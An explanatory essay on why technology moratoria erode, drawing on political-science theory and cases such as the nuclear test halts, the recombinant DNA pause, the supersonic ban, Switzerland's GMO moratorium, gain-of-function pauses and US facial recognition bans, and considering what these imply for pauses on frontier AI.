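# Why technology moratoria erode and what that predicts for pauses on frontier AI

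## What a moratorium is and how one can end

A moratorium is a halt to an activity, intended to be temporary or left open to review. Legislatures impose moratoria by law, governments agree on them with one another, and companies and scientists declare them for their own work. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. Since 2019, American cities and states have restricted police use of facial recognition, some for a fixed term and some indefinitely. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed or promised halts to work on the most capable AI systems. Many earlier halts ended early, lapsed on schedule or stopped less than they appeared to, so their history bears on how long an AI halt might last.

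### Terms

A ban is a prohibition with no end date, such as San Francisco's 2019 ordinance forbidding city departments to use facial recognition. A ban stays in force unless legislators repeal it. A pause is a halt to developing, training or selling a technology, and is usually a company's own decision. In June 2020, for example, Amazon stopped selling its face-matching software to police for a year. A company can also promise a conditional pause in advance, as the AI company Anthropic did in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk that it first published in September 2023.

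A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Supporters of a ban with such a clause must therefore find a majority to renew it by a date they chose years earlier, whereas an ordinary ban stays in force until its opponents find a majority to repeal it. California's restriction on facial recognition in police body cameras, in force from 2020, was set to expire on January 1, 2023, under a sunset clause.

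An exception is a use that the restriction permits, either from the start or by later amendment. The 1963 nuclear test treaty banned explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Preemption happens when a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one, so a city's moratorium can end without a vote in the city. Congress preempted state rules in 1978, when it deregulated the airlines and barred states from regulating fares.

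### Facial recognition and frontier AI

A facial recognition search starts with one photograph, often a still from a security camera. Software turns the face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for every face in a database, such as a collection of mugshots, and returns the closest matches as possible identifications. Live facial recognition scans faces on camera feeds as people pass and alerts an operator when one resembles a face on a watch list. Police use of the two needs different oversight. An officer whose city forbids searches can send the photograph to a colleague in another agency and wait for an answer. Live recognition is harder to get from another agency because it requires cameras, a watch list and people on hand to respond.

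Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can drop out of the category within a year even if it hasn't changed. A pause could restrict training, typically by capping training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It could restrict release while still letting companies build and keep models. It could restrict internal use, where a company uses an unreleased model for its own coding and research. Or it could restrict the specialized chips that training depends on. Each option leaves gaps. For example, a halt to releases doesn't restrict how a company uses its models internally, and a cap on training doesn't stop the use of existing models.

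### Six endings

A moratorium or ban can meet any of these fates, and sometimes several in turn:

- Expiry: the end date arrives and nobody renews the rule.
- Repeal: legislators vote to remove it, or a company withdraws its promise. Preemption has the same effect from above.
- Narrowing by exception: the rule stays in force while lawmakers permit more and more uses.
- Circumvention: people obtain the restricted result by a route that the rule does not cover or that nobody polices.
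- Replacement by standing rules: legislators exchange the halt for lasting conditions on use, such as a warrant requirement.
- Survival: the rule remains in force and people still obey it.

Expiry and repeal leave a date or a recorded vote, while circumvention may leave no public trace. Replacement is hard to classify because many moratoria exist to buy time for writing rules, and one that gives way to good rules has achieved its purpose. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Eric Patashnik and Julian Zelizer, who study what happens to American laws after enactment, concede that ending a policy nobody meant to be permanent may be appropriate, but they observe that policymakers may not agree on when the conditions that justified it have passed.

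### Two measures of durability

A restriction's durability depends on how long it stays in force and how much of the restricted activity it stops during that time. Suppose the police in each of two towns run 200 facial recognition searches a year. The first town bans searches, and the ban lasts ten years, but its officers send 180 photographs a year to the county sheriff, who runs the searches for them. The second town passes a two-year moratorium that also covers requests to other agencies, and searches there fall to 10 a year before the moratorium expires.

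| | Time in force | Share of searches stopped | Searches prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 10 years | 10% | 200 |
| Second town | 2 years | 95% | 380 |

The second town's moratorium prevented nearly twice as many searches as the first town's ban, although a newspaper would report that the moratorium failed and the ban is still in force. If demand is steady, the number of searches prevented is the yearly demand multiplied by the share stopped and the years in force. But demand is rarely steady. If the software improves, police would have run more searches each year without the restriction, and anyone estimating the share stopped has to guess how many.

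The multiplication also works better for some technologies than others. It suits police searches because their harm grows roughly with their number. It suits frontier AI less well if the fear is that somebody will build one particular dangerous system, because a pause that stops 95% of training may achieve little if the remaining 5% includes the leading developer.

### Concentrated and diffuse interests

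Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), summarized in his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), gives the standard explanation of why a popular restriction can lose to a smaller number of opponents. A political victory benefits every member of a group, including those who did nothing to win it. If an industry consists of two equal firms, each receives half the gain from any lobbying it pays for, which may be reason enough to pay. In a group of ten equal members, each receives a tenth, and in a group of a million, each receives a millionth. Small groups therefore tend to organize, and very large ones mostly do not unless they have what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. A union has such an incentive if it makes membership a condition of employment. Consumers have no such incentive, and Olson notes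 that no major country has most of its consumers in an organization working mainly in their interest.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this kind of reasoning to regulation by asking who gains and who pays. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation*, sets out the four resulting kinds of politics:

| | Benefits spread widely | Benefits fall on a few |
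|---|---|---|
| Costs spread widely | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
| Costs fall on a few | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest group politics |

A moratorium on a technology is usually an example of entrepreneurial politics. The technology's sellers and main users bear the cost, while the public gets a protection that few people notice from day to day. Someone, such as a legislator or a campaign group, has to rouse the public for long enough to pass it. This pattern predicts that vendors and police departments will keep lobbying afterwards while most supporters turn to other things, and that exceptions or repeal will follow.

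Environmental law is the best evidence against treating this as inevitable. The political scientist R. Shep Melnick recalls that in 1955 Marver Bernstein described regulation as the product of brief public agitation, followed by an agency's slow surrender to the companies it regulates. American reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew that account and designed statutes to resist it, with detailed rules, strict deadlines and a right for citizens to sue. Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* reports that environmental regulation then grew stricter over time. Campaign groups lasted for decades, partly on small donations from people who believed in the cause. Some companies changed sides, including American makers of ozone-depleting chemicals, who endorsed the treaty restricting those chemicals once they saw a profit in it. Melnick concludes that Olson's and Bernstein's models were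 "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete."

So a moratorium should last longer where citizens can enforce it in court, where a permanent organization watches over it, or where some firms gain from it. Melnick doubts that support from firms is enough alone, since business allies seldom start such policies and cannot sustain them for long once the people who believe in them lose power.

New technologies pose a further difficulty. DeLong relays a question from the legal scholar Peter Schuck about what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed, which fairly describes frontier AI. A voter who expects AI to cure diseases may see a pause as a cost to everyone. In that case the politics is majoritarian, and Wilson's scheme gives no reason to expect industry to win by default.

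### Focusing events

Olson's argument makes it puzzling that restrictions with diffuse benefits pass at all. One explanation is that a shock temporarily gives everyone the same concern. John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland made it precise enough to study in his 1997 book *After Disaster*, which covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals possible future harm. The harm is or could be concentrated in one place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same moment.

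The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will have a political effect. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings attract enormous attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) review the research in *During Disaster* and find that many disasters fail to mobilize people and that a single event tends not to open a window for new policy. Experience of the problem usually has to accumulate first. The window then stays open only about as long as the public and the press keep paying attention.

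Corporate scandals seem to work similarly. According to a review in Prospect, Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue in *Billionaire Backlash* that a scandal can make industry-friendly legislators too embarrassed to block action, "at least temporarily."

This theory predicts that moratoria will be adopted in clusters soon after a scandal or tragedy and will be weak once attention moves on. Under the theory, such events can help either side. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event. A notorious crime that police say they could have solved with facial recognition could create an opportunity for repeal. A gradual rise in crime would have a slower effect, as an indicator, the policy scholars' term for a statistic that documents a worsening problem.

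DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 dominated the agendas of Congress and the news media but did not fit the classic definition of a focusing event, because it arrived gradually and experts had expected something like it. Harm from AI might also build up over years, or it might come as a single accident, and the theory makes a clear prediction only for the accident.

### Why some reforms last

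Passing a law does not guarantee that it will last. Patashnik and Weaver (2020) complain in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* that policy analysts usually ask whether a proposal can win enough votes, and rarely whether it will build a constituency afterwards. They distinguish self-reinforcing feedback, in which a policy creates its own defenders, from self-undermining feedback, in which it creates opponents or disappoints its supporters. Social Security in the United States is a familiar example of self-reinforcing feedback. It was at risk in its early years because it collected taxes from 1937 but was not due to pay retirement benefits until 1942. Congress moved the payments forward to 1940 and made them more generous, and retired people became a powerful group with a reason to protect the program.

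Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that lasting reforms also break up the old arrangement of agencies and interests around a policy. When Congress deregulated the airlines, it wrote a sunset clause for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had shielded them from competition, so opponents of deregulation lost their institutional base. A sunset clause can therefore entrench a reform when it ends the old regime. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many loopholes but left Congress's procedures for writing tax bills unchanged, and lobbyists used those procedures to win new loopholes.

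By these standards a typical moratorium starts out weak. It pays nobody. It leaves the vendors, databases and trained officers in place, and because it is temporary, the vendors and officers have a reason to wait. Patashnik and Zelizer describe a close parallel in the Civilian Conservation Corps, a jobs program created in 1933 that Congress treated as a short-term measure. It never acquired a permanent administrative home or a political base, and it ended when the Second World War drew young people into the army and the factories. They also expect opponents of any law that originated in a crisis to argue, once the crisis fades, that it is no longer needed.

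Under this theory, therefore, restrictions that dismantle something, for example by cancelling contracts or deleting a database, should last longer than those that only order people to stop. Restrictions passed by wide majorities should also last longer, since laws that pass against heavy opposition are more likely to be amended later. But even a law with wide support can be undone. In 1988 Congress passed an expansion of Medicare, the health program for older Americans, by an overwhelming vote, then repealed it about a year later after opponents falsely claimed that every retired person would owe the maximum $800 charge. Patashnik said in an interview with the Niskanen Center that opponents can also regroup when decisions move to another venue. For a city ordinance, that venue may be the state legislature.

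### Why a list of reversals gives no rate

Because the press covers repeals but not bans that stay in force, anyone who collects cases from press reports will find mostly failures. Ten repeals would be 83% of all moratoria if legislatures had adopted twelve, but only 10% if they had adopted a hundred. Calculating the repeal rate requires listing moratoria when they are adopted and tracking every one, including those that stay in force.

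Scholars of lasting policy have made the opposite mistake. Patashnik and Zelizer quote Andrea Campbell's criticism that research on feedback was "selecting on the dependent variable," meaning that researchers studied policies where feedback had appeared and neglected those where it had not. An older literature held that government programs almost never die. Later counts corrected that view. A federal spending program has about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years, so roughly 90 in 100 last ten years. That figure is a poor guide to moratoria, because spending programs have recipients who defend them.

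Even a complete list of moratoria can mislead. Rules adopted last year have had little time to fail, and a rule that police quietly circumvent will be listed as surviving. The list also omits moratoria that were proposed but never enacted. Congress considered amendments to the Clean Air Act in nearly every session of the 1980s but passed none until 1990, and Melnick observes that people trying to build coalitions for such legislation fail far more often than they succeed. The moratoria that were enacted usually passed at a favorable moment, and a proposed AI pause has yet to be enacted.

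## Earlier moratoria on nuclear tests, gene technology and supersonic flight

Each of the five famous cases has left a long record of who lost money or advantage, whether anyone could check compliance, and what was ready to replace the moratorium, though five such cases can't show how often moratoria fail.

### Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 and since

By 1958 fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests worried people far from any test site. On March 31, days after completing its most extensive test series to date, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and urged the other nuclear powers to do the same. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a system for detecting tests was technically feasible. On August 22 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, provided the Soviet Union did not resume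 its own. The negotiations began on October 31.

The United States finished a test series in Nevada on October 30, 1958, just before the halt was to begin, and the Soviet Union fired two more shots on November 1 and 3. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower protested the Soviet tests and said they released the United States from its offer, but he kept the halt going.

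Weapons builders lost the most from the test suspension. *Time* reported in 1959 that it seriously hindered American research on compact weapons with less fallout, and that the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission objected to prolonging it. Eisenhower overruled them and extended it by two months. He then let it lapse at the end of 1959, announcing in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States considered itself free to test again but would give notice before doing so. For the next twenty months, American restraint had no firmer basis than this pledge to give notice.

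On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on that evening, American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand, and the White House replied within about two hours. Soviet testing began on September 1, ending a halt of 34 months, and President Kennedy ordered underground tests on September 5. By the end of October, the Soviet series had included a bomb of about fifty megatons, the largest ever exploded. Such a series takes more than two days to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been getting ready during the moratorium, which did not forbid preparations.

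The National Security Archive (2003), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, says that pressure for testing on both sides both ended the moratorium and shaped the 1963 treaty. The treaty banned the kinds of tests that each side could verify from a distance. An explosion in the atmosphere leaves debris that other countries can collect, but telling a small underground test from an earthquake seemed to require on-site inspections, and the two governments could not agree on how many to allow. Underground tests therefore stayed legal, and the United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 tests after signing the treaty.

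A later moratorium has been far more successful. The largest nuclear powers have voluntarily refrained from explosive tests since the 1990s, even though the treaty meant to make the halt binding has never come into force. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996, and 179 states have ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The United States, Russia and China are among the states refusing to ratify it (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

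In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume nuclear testing. President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that this department does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion, so it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Such accusations are hard to settle because a country can muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make such tests easier to detect.

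Self-interest probably explains why a promise with imperfect verification has lasted thirty years. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) found that specialists agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other nations would do the same and catch up on nuclear knowledge. Computer simulations and laboratory experiments also now help the United States maintain its warheads without exploding them. Eisenhower promised to continue laboratory work during the first moratorium, but in 1959 that work could not replace tests.

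### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

Recombinant DNA methods join genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or new toxins, and inserting DNA from tumor-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria.

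The halt was voluntary and lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stronger laboratory barriers and weaker bacteria required for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. It began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 as the feared harms failed to appear, and amended versions still apply.

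Researchers lost time and perhaps priority, but hardly any money, because Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until April 1976. Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, but the field was small, and a scientist who broke the pause could gain no credit without publishing the result. That check had limits, as a San Francisco team showed in 1977 when it admitted that it had cloned an insulin gene with material NIH had not yet approved. The team had by then destroyed the clones.

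Cambridge, Massachusetts, also halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT in July 1976. The next February, it replaced the moratorium with an ordinance that extended the federal rules to all such work in the city. Both halts ended quickly because the people who wanted to resume the experiments had a reason to help write the rules.

### Supersonic flight over land, since 1973

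An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves that people on the ground hear as a boom like thunder. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) conducted supersonic test flights over the American public in the 1960s and 1970s, and people reacted angrily. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) recounts that in 1973 the agency banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the country without special authorization. Its stated aim was to protect people from booms, but it restricted speed because researchers could not identify a level of boom that people would accept and the agency could not monitor or control booms well enough. The rule is a ban rather than a moratorium, although the FAA said at the time that future aircraft might be able to fly without a boom reaching the ground.

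Violations of the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land are easy to detect because everyone under the flight path hears the sonic boom. The ban also hurt few American companies, since Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. The main loser was the Anglo-French Concorde, which could still reach New York over the ocean.

For decades the FAA had no rule ready to replace the ban. It sought information on noise standards in 1986, proposed airport noise limits in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research. Later an American company, Boom Supersonic, gained an interest in ending the ban. On February 10, 2025, it demonstrated "Mach cutoff", flying at a speed and height where the atmosphere bends the shock waves upward before they reach the ground. On June 6 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The deadline was 180 days, according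 to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes regulations.

That deadline passed in December 2025. The FAA published only a proposal, on July 2, 2026, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). Under the proposal, operators could fly at supersonic speed if they showed that the pressure of any boom at the surface would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. Even the softened booms that NASA is studying with its X-59 aircraft would have to meet this limit.

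The proposal therefore keeps most of the 1973 protection but drops the speed limit. Its development fits Olson's argument about concentrated interests. The FAA held eight listening sessions with manufacturers and trade associations in August 2025, while residents had to wait for the public comment period a year later. Congress is moving in the same direction. The House passed a repeal bill on March 24, 2026, and AviationPros' *Boom Supersonic-friendly US Senate bill advances to floor debate* reports bipartisan committee support for the Senate version. The Senate bill would permit supersonic flight only if no boom reaches the ground, according to its sponsor (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

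The ban was still in force when comments closed in August 2026. Even a final rule would not start passenger service, because the FAA has not set noise limits for takeoff and landing and expects that no manufacturer will seek certification until it does.

### Genetically modified crops in Switzerland, since 2005

Swiss voters imposed a moratorium on genetically modified organisms in farming in November 2005 by approving a national citizens' initiative. According to the Swiss government's *GMO-free agriculture*, nobody could grow genetically modified plants or use genetically modified animals to produce food until November 27, 2010, but researchers could sow modified seed under strict controls. The Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* notes that imports of modified food and animal feed remained possible.

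Parliament has since extended the moratorium five times, most recently in June 2025, until the end of 2030, but the reasons have changed. In 2009 the government wanted time to develop scientific principles. In 2021 the minister Simonetta Sommaruga said that the public and the farming industry still wanted agriculture without genetic modification and that this gave Swiss farming a competitive advantage, according to the campaign site GMWatch. By 2025 the government was drafting a law on newer methods such as gene editing, and supporters of an extension feared a legal gap if the moratorium expired first. The House voted 153 to 42 for the extension, according to Swissinfo. Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years* describes an earlier plan for a shorter extension.

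Switzerland's 21-year moratorium on modified crops may have prevented very little planting, so hardly anyone there seems to have lost much. The country has never authorized a modified crop, according to naturalsciences.ch. Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering* reports that Albert Rösti, the environment minister, said older gene technology "has not delivered what was promised" and that conditions for it were lacking worldwide. He is wrong about the Americas, where farmers in the United States alone grow modified crops on more than 70 million hectares, but roughly right about Switzerland's neighbors. The European Union permits one modified maize, and few farmers outside Spain and Portugal grow it.

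Demand for gene-edited plants may prove stronger. ISAAA's *Swiss Parliament Eases Restriction for Gene Editing* (2022) reports that when parliament extended the moratorium in 2022, it also told the government to propose rules for gene editing by mid-2024. The government opened consultation on a draft law in April 2025, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament exempted some gene-edited plants from its older rules, a vote that Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the most radical change in the field in three decades. Farmers in countries neighboring Switzerland will soon be able to grow such plants, and inspectors may have no laboratory test that can distinguish them from conventionally bred ones.

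### Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017 and since 2025

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new or stronger traits, sometimes including the ability to spread more easily. In 2014, accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories cast doubt on safety even at respected institutions. On October 17, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals through the respiratory tract. The pause would last until the government adopted a policy on such work, which it expected to do in less than a year. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

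The U.S. pause on funding high-risk virus research lasted 38 months and bound some researchers more tightly than others. Work under federal contracts stopped, but the U.S. Government (2014) described the pause as voluntary for work already funded by grants. Researchers with private money could continue. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the moratorium paused 21 projects and that officials later funded 10 of them case by case, so only about half of the federal projects it covered stayed paused for the full term.

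NIH lifted the funding pause on gain-of-function research on December 19, 2017, when the health department issued a framework for reviewing proposals (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). Some virologists had experiments waiting. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin told CIDRAP, an infectious disease center with its own news service, that his team would propose work it could not do during the pause (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

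The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the framework a small step forward but saw a flaw in its requirement that applicants show no safer method could answer their question. If the question was whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment could answer it. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins would have preferred to see the framework working before the moratorium ended. Francis Collins, the NIH director, did not consider it a particularly significant change.

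A second halt began on May 5, 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order. Two days later, NIH imposed its first restrictions on applications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June, NIH ended support for dangerous work in countries of concern or with weak oversight and suspended other projects (NIH, 2025).

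This order covered far more than the three kinds of virus named in 2014, and it hurt more people than the 2014 pause, which had affected a small group of virologists. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, reported more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research. Within weeks, forty organizations had signed the American Society for Microbiology's protest, *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* (2025). A wider definition stops more research, but it also gives more people a reason to oppose the pause.

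The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The government issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for work that could do serious harm in any of seven ways, such as making an organism more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. Borderline proposals go to a review body that the funding agencies themselves establish. Biosafety advocates consider oversight independent of the health department ideal, but Reason (2025) pointed out that this would need an act of Congress.

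Researchers must state in writing whether their projects fall under the prohibition, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A researcher who fails to report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The prohibition still does not cover private laboratories. In 2017 Lipsitch wanted the moratorium extended to privately funded work, and the 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all such work still requires legislation. The 2025 suspension continues until the review system exists and the agencies have issued their own guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027.

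### Why Switzerland kept renewing

| | Length first planned | Actual length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | 1 year | 34 months | New tests, then a partial treaty |
| Recombinant DNA | Until a conference could meet | 7 months | Containment rules |
| Supersonic flight | No end date | 53 years so far | A proposed noise limit |
| Swiss crops | 5 years | 21 years so far | A draft law on gene editing |
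| Gain-of-function funding | Under 1 year | 38 months | Case-by-case review, then a new halt |

All three halts with a planned length lasted longer than planned, although the word "erosion" suggests the opposite. Usually this was because diplomats, officials and legislators took longer than they had expected to write what was supposed to follow, and the halt continued in the meantime.

The Swiss moratorium lasted longest because a single parliament could renew it and nobody with much to lose opposed it. Even farmers could regard the rule as a selling point. The nuclear moratorium lasted only while two rival governments both chose not to test. Legislators in California and Baltimore later faced the same kind of deadline as the Swiss parliament, but let their restrictions on facial recognition expire. The outcome therefore depends not just on the sunset clause but on who has gained or lost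 since legislators last voted.

Switzerland also let research and imports continue. These exceptions narrowed the moratorium but removed opposition from the two groups most likely to campaign against it, scientists and food importers.

### How common is restraint?

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks that people underestimate how often societies decline to develop a technology. In *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, he argues that people remember the weapons states built far better than those they left unbuilt. He adds that when a state turns down a promising technology, people tend to conclude afterwards that it would never have worked. Maas finds the record of restraint imperfect, but better than one would expect from rational self-interest and better than many people expected at the time.

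His essay gives a cause for many of its examples, so readers can test the argument. It covers 18 cases, counting each technology, or each group he names together, as one.

| Cause given by Maas | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Risk or treaty commitments | Exotic nuclear delivery and missile defense systems; weather control in the Vietnam War | 2 |
| Risk and cost together | Nuclear-powered aircraft | 1 |
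| Government policy, motive not stated | Japan's restrictions on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns | 1 |
| Infighting or conflicts of interest | India's nuclear weapons; early Soviet long-range missiles; French hovertrains | 3 |
| Oversight, legal error, taste or redirected funding | Flying shuttle; English sawmills; electric cars; early neural networks; a US military program on thinking machines | 5 |
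| No specific cause | Ten-gigaton bomb; abandoned nuclear weapons programs; radiological weapons; a Soviet computer network; biological weapons; copper needles in orbit | 6 |

Maas attributes three of the 18 to concern about danger or to a treaty, though cost also played a part in one of those three. Lack of demand explains one more, the electric car, which lost buyers to gasoline cars in the early twentieth century. Most of the others reflect neither deliberate restraint nor simple economics. The flying shuttle, for example, went undeveloped because weavers had not thought of it.

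The clearest cases are also weaker than they first appear. The United States stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, after journalists exposed the program, and the treaty against such warfare came five years later. Excalibur, an X-ray laser for missile defense, never worked as its promoters had promised. The United States dropped its nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, when ballistic missiles could do the job, and in October 2025 Russia announced a long flight by its own nuclear-powered cruise missile. In the cases without a stated cause, communications satellites made the copper needles redundant, and Soviet ministries fought over who would pay for the computer network.

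The abandoned nuclear weapons programs are much better evidence. Maas counts 31 to 38 programs that states undertook or considered and says that a majority, so at least 16, ended. Counted individually, those would make up nearly half the list. These states turned down something of obvious military value. Sweden gave up its program amid domestic opposition, South Korea and Taiwan gave up theirs under American pressure, and South Africa dismantled finished bombs. The states chose to stop, though a stronger ally had often made that choice attractive.

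Maas is right that competition does not make every powerful technology inevitable. But his list leaves out the technologies that governments considered and then built, so it cannot show that restraint is common. He writes that past restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain development path with no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions absent or weaker in AI.

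### The objection from profit

The usual objection to comparing these moratoria with a pause on AI is that none of them kept companies from earning revenue on the scale that AI developers expect. The objection is sound for most of the five cases. The recombinant DNA pause came before there was an industry, the supersonic ban mainly affected a foreign aircraft, Swiss farmers had little interest in planting modified crops, and the first gain-of-function pause affected about twenty projects.

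Germany's nuclear phase-out is a partial counterexample. In 2010 the government extended the operating lives of the country's nuclear power stations, a decision worth an estimated €73 billion in extra profit to their owners. It reversed the decision after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the last reactors closed in 2023, despite the expected profits and energy companies' lawsuits for billions. But Germany could get electricity from other sources, and no rival country could gain a lasting lead by keeping its own reactors running.

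The nuclear test moratorium of the 1990s suggests that a halt can last even when national survival is at stake. The great powers have refrained from testing for three decades, partly because the leading power expects renewed testing to help its rivals more than itself. On this view, a halt's effect on each party's relative position matters more than the technology's total value. A leading AI developer might accept a pause that bound its competitors equally, and if the pause covered only training, it could keep selling its existing models.

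A weakness of the reply is that a nuclear power that stops testing keeps a working arsenal, which simulation helps to maintain, while an AI company that stops training has no comparable substitute for the next model. Its rivals can also use the time to catch up unless the pause binds them too.

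## How facial recognition came to be restricted in the United States, 2019–2020

On May 14, 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to forbid city departments, including the police, to use facial recognition, the first such ban in an American city. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, writes that the false arrest of Denise Green, whose car a license plate reader had mistaken for a stolen one, led the city to rethink surveillance. The dissenter, Catherine Stefani, said that amendments had not settled her concerns about public safety, according to VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019).

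Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, also passed bans in 2019. Boston followed on June 24, 2020, Portland, Oregon, on September 9 and New Orleans on December 17. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) reports that about two dozen state and local governments restricted the technology between 2019 and 2021. Some of these laws were narrow, such as California's, which covered only cameras that officers carry. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, counted 17 communities that banned government use outright in the three years after San Francisco's vote.

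### The evidence before the councils

The best-known study, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial products that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's, which is a different task from facial recognition. Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so the researchers assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by skin type and sex and counted each product's wrong guesses.

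| Share of guesses that were wrong | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

An error rate of 35% is very poor, since a coin toss would be wrong half the time. The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included both skin types, and found the same pattern.

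People soon cited these figures as error rates for identifying suspects. Security Sales & Integration's *Boston Bans Use of Facial Recognition Technology by City Departments* (2020), for example, uses the 35% figure as evidence that the technology misidentifies people of color. But the figures measure errors in guessing a person's sex, and software that does this badly can still be good at finding a person in a database.

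The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that has tested facial recognition for two decades, examined whether recognition software had a similar problem. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, drawn from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

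The rate of false negatives, in which an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person, usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. The rate of false positives, in which it matches photographs of two different people, often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good application photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European ones, although several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. In American mugshots, the false positive rate was highest for American Indians. Women had more false positives than men.

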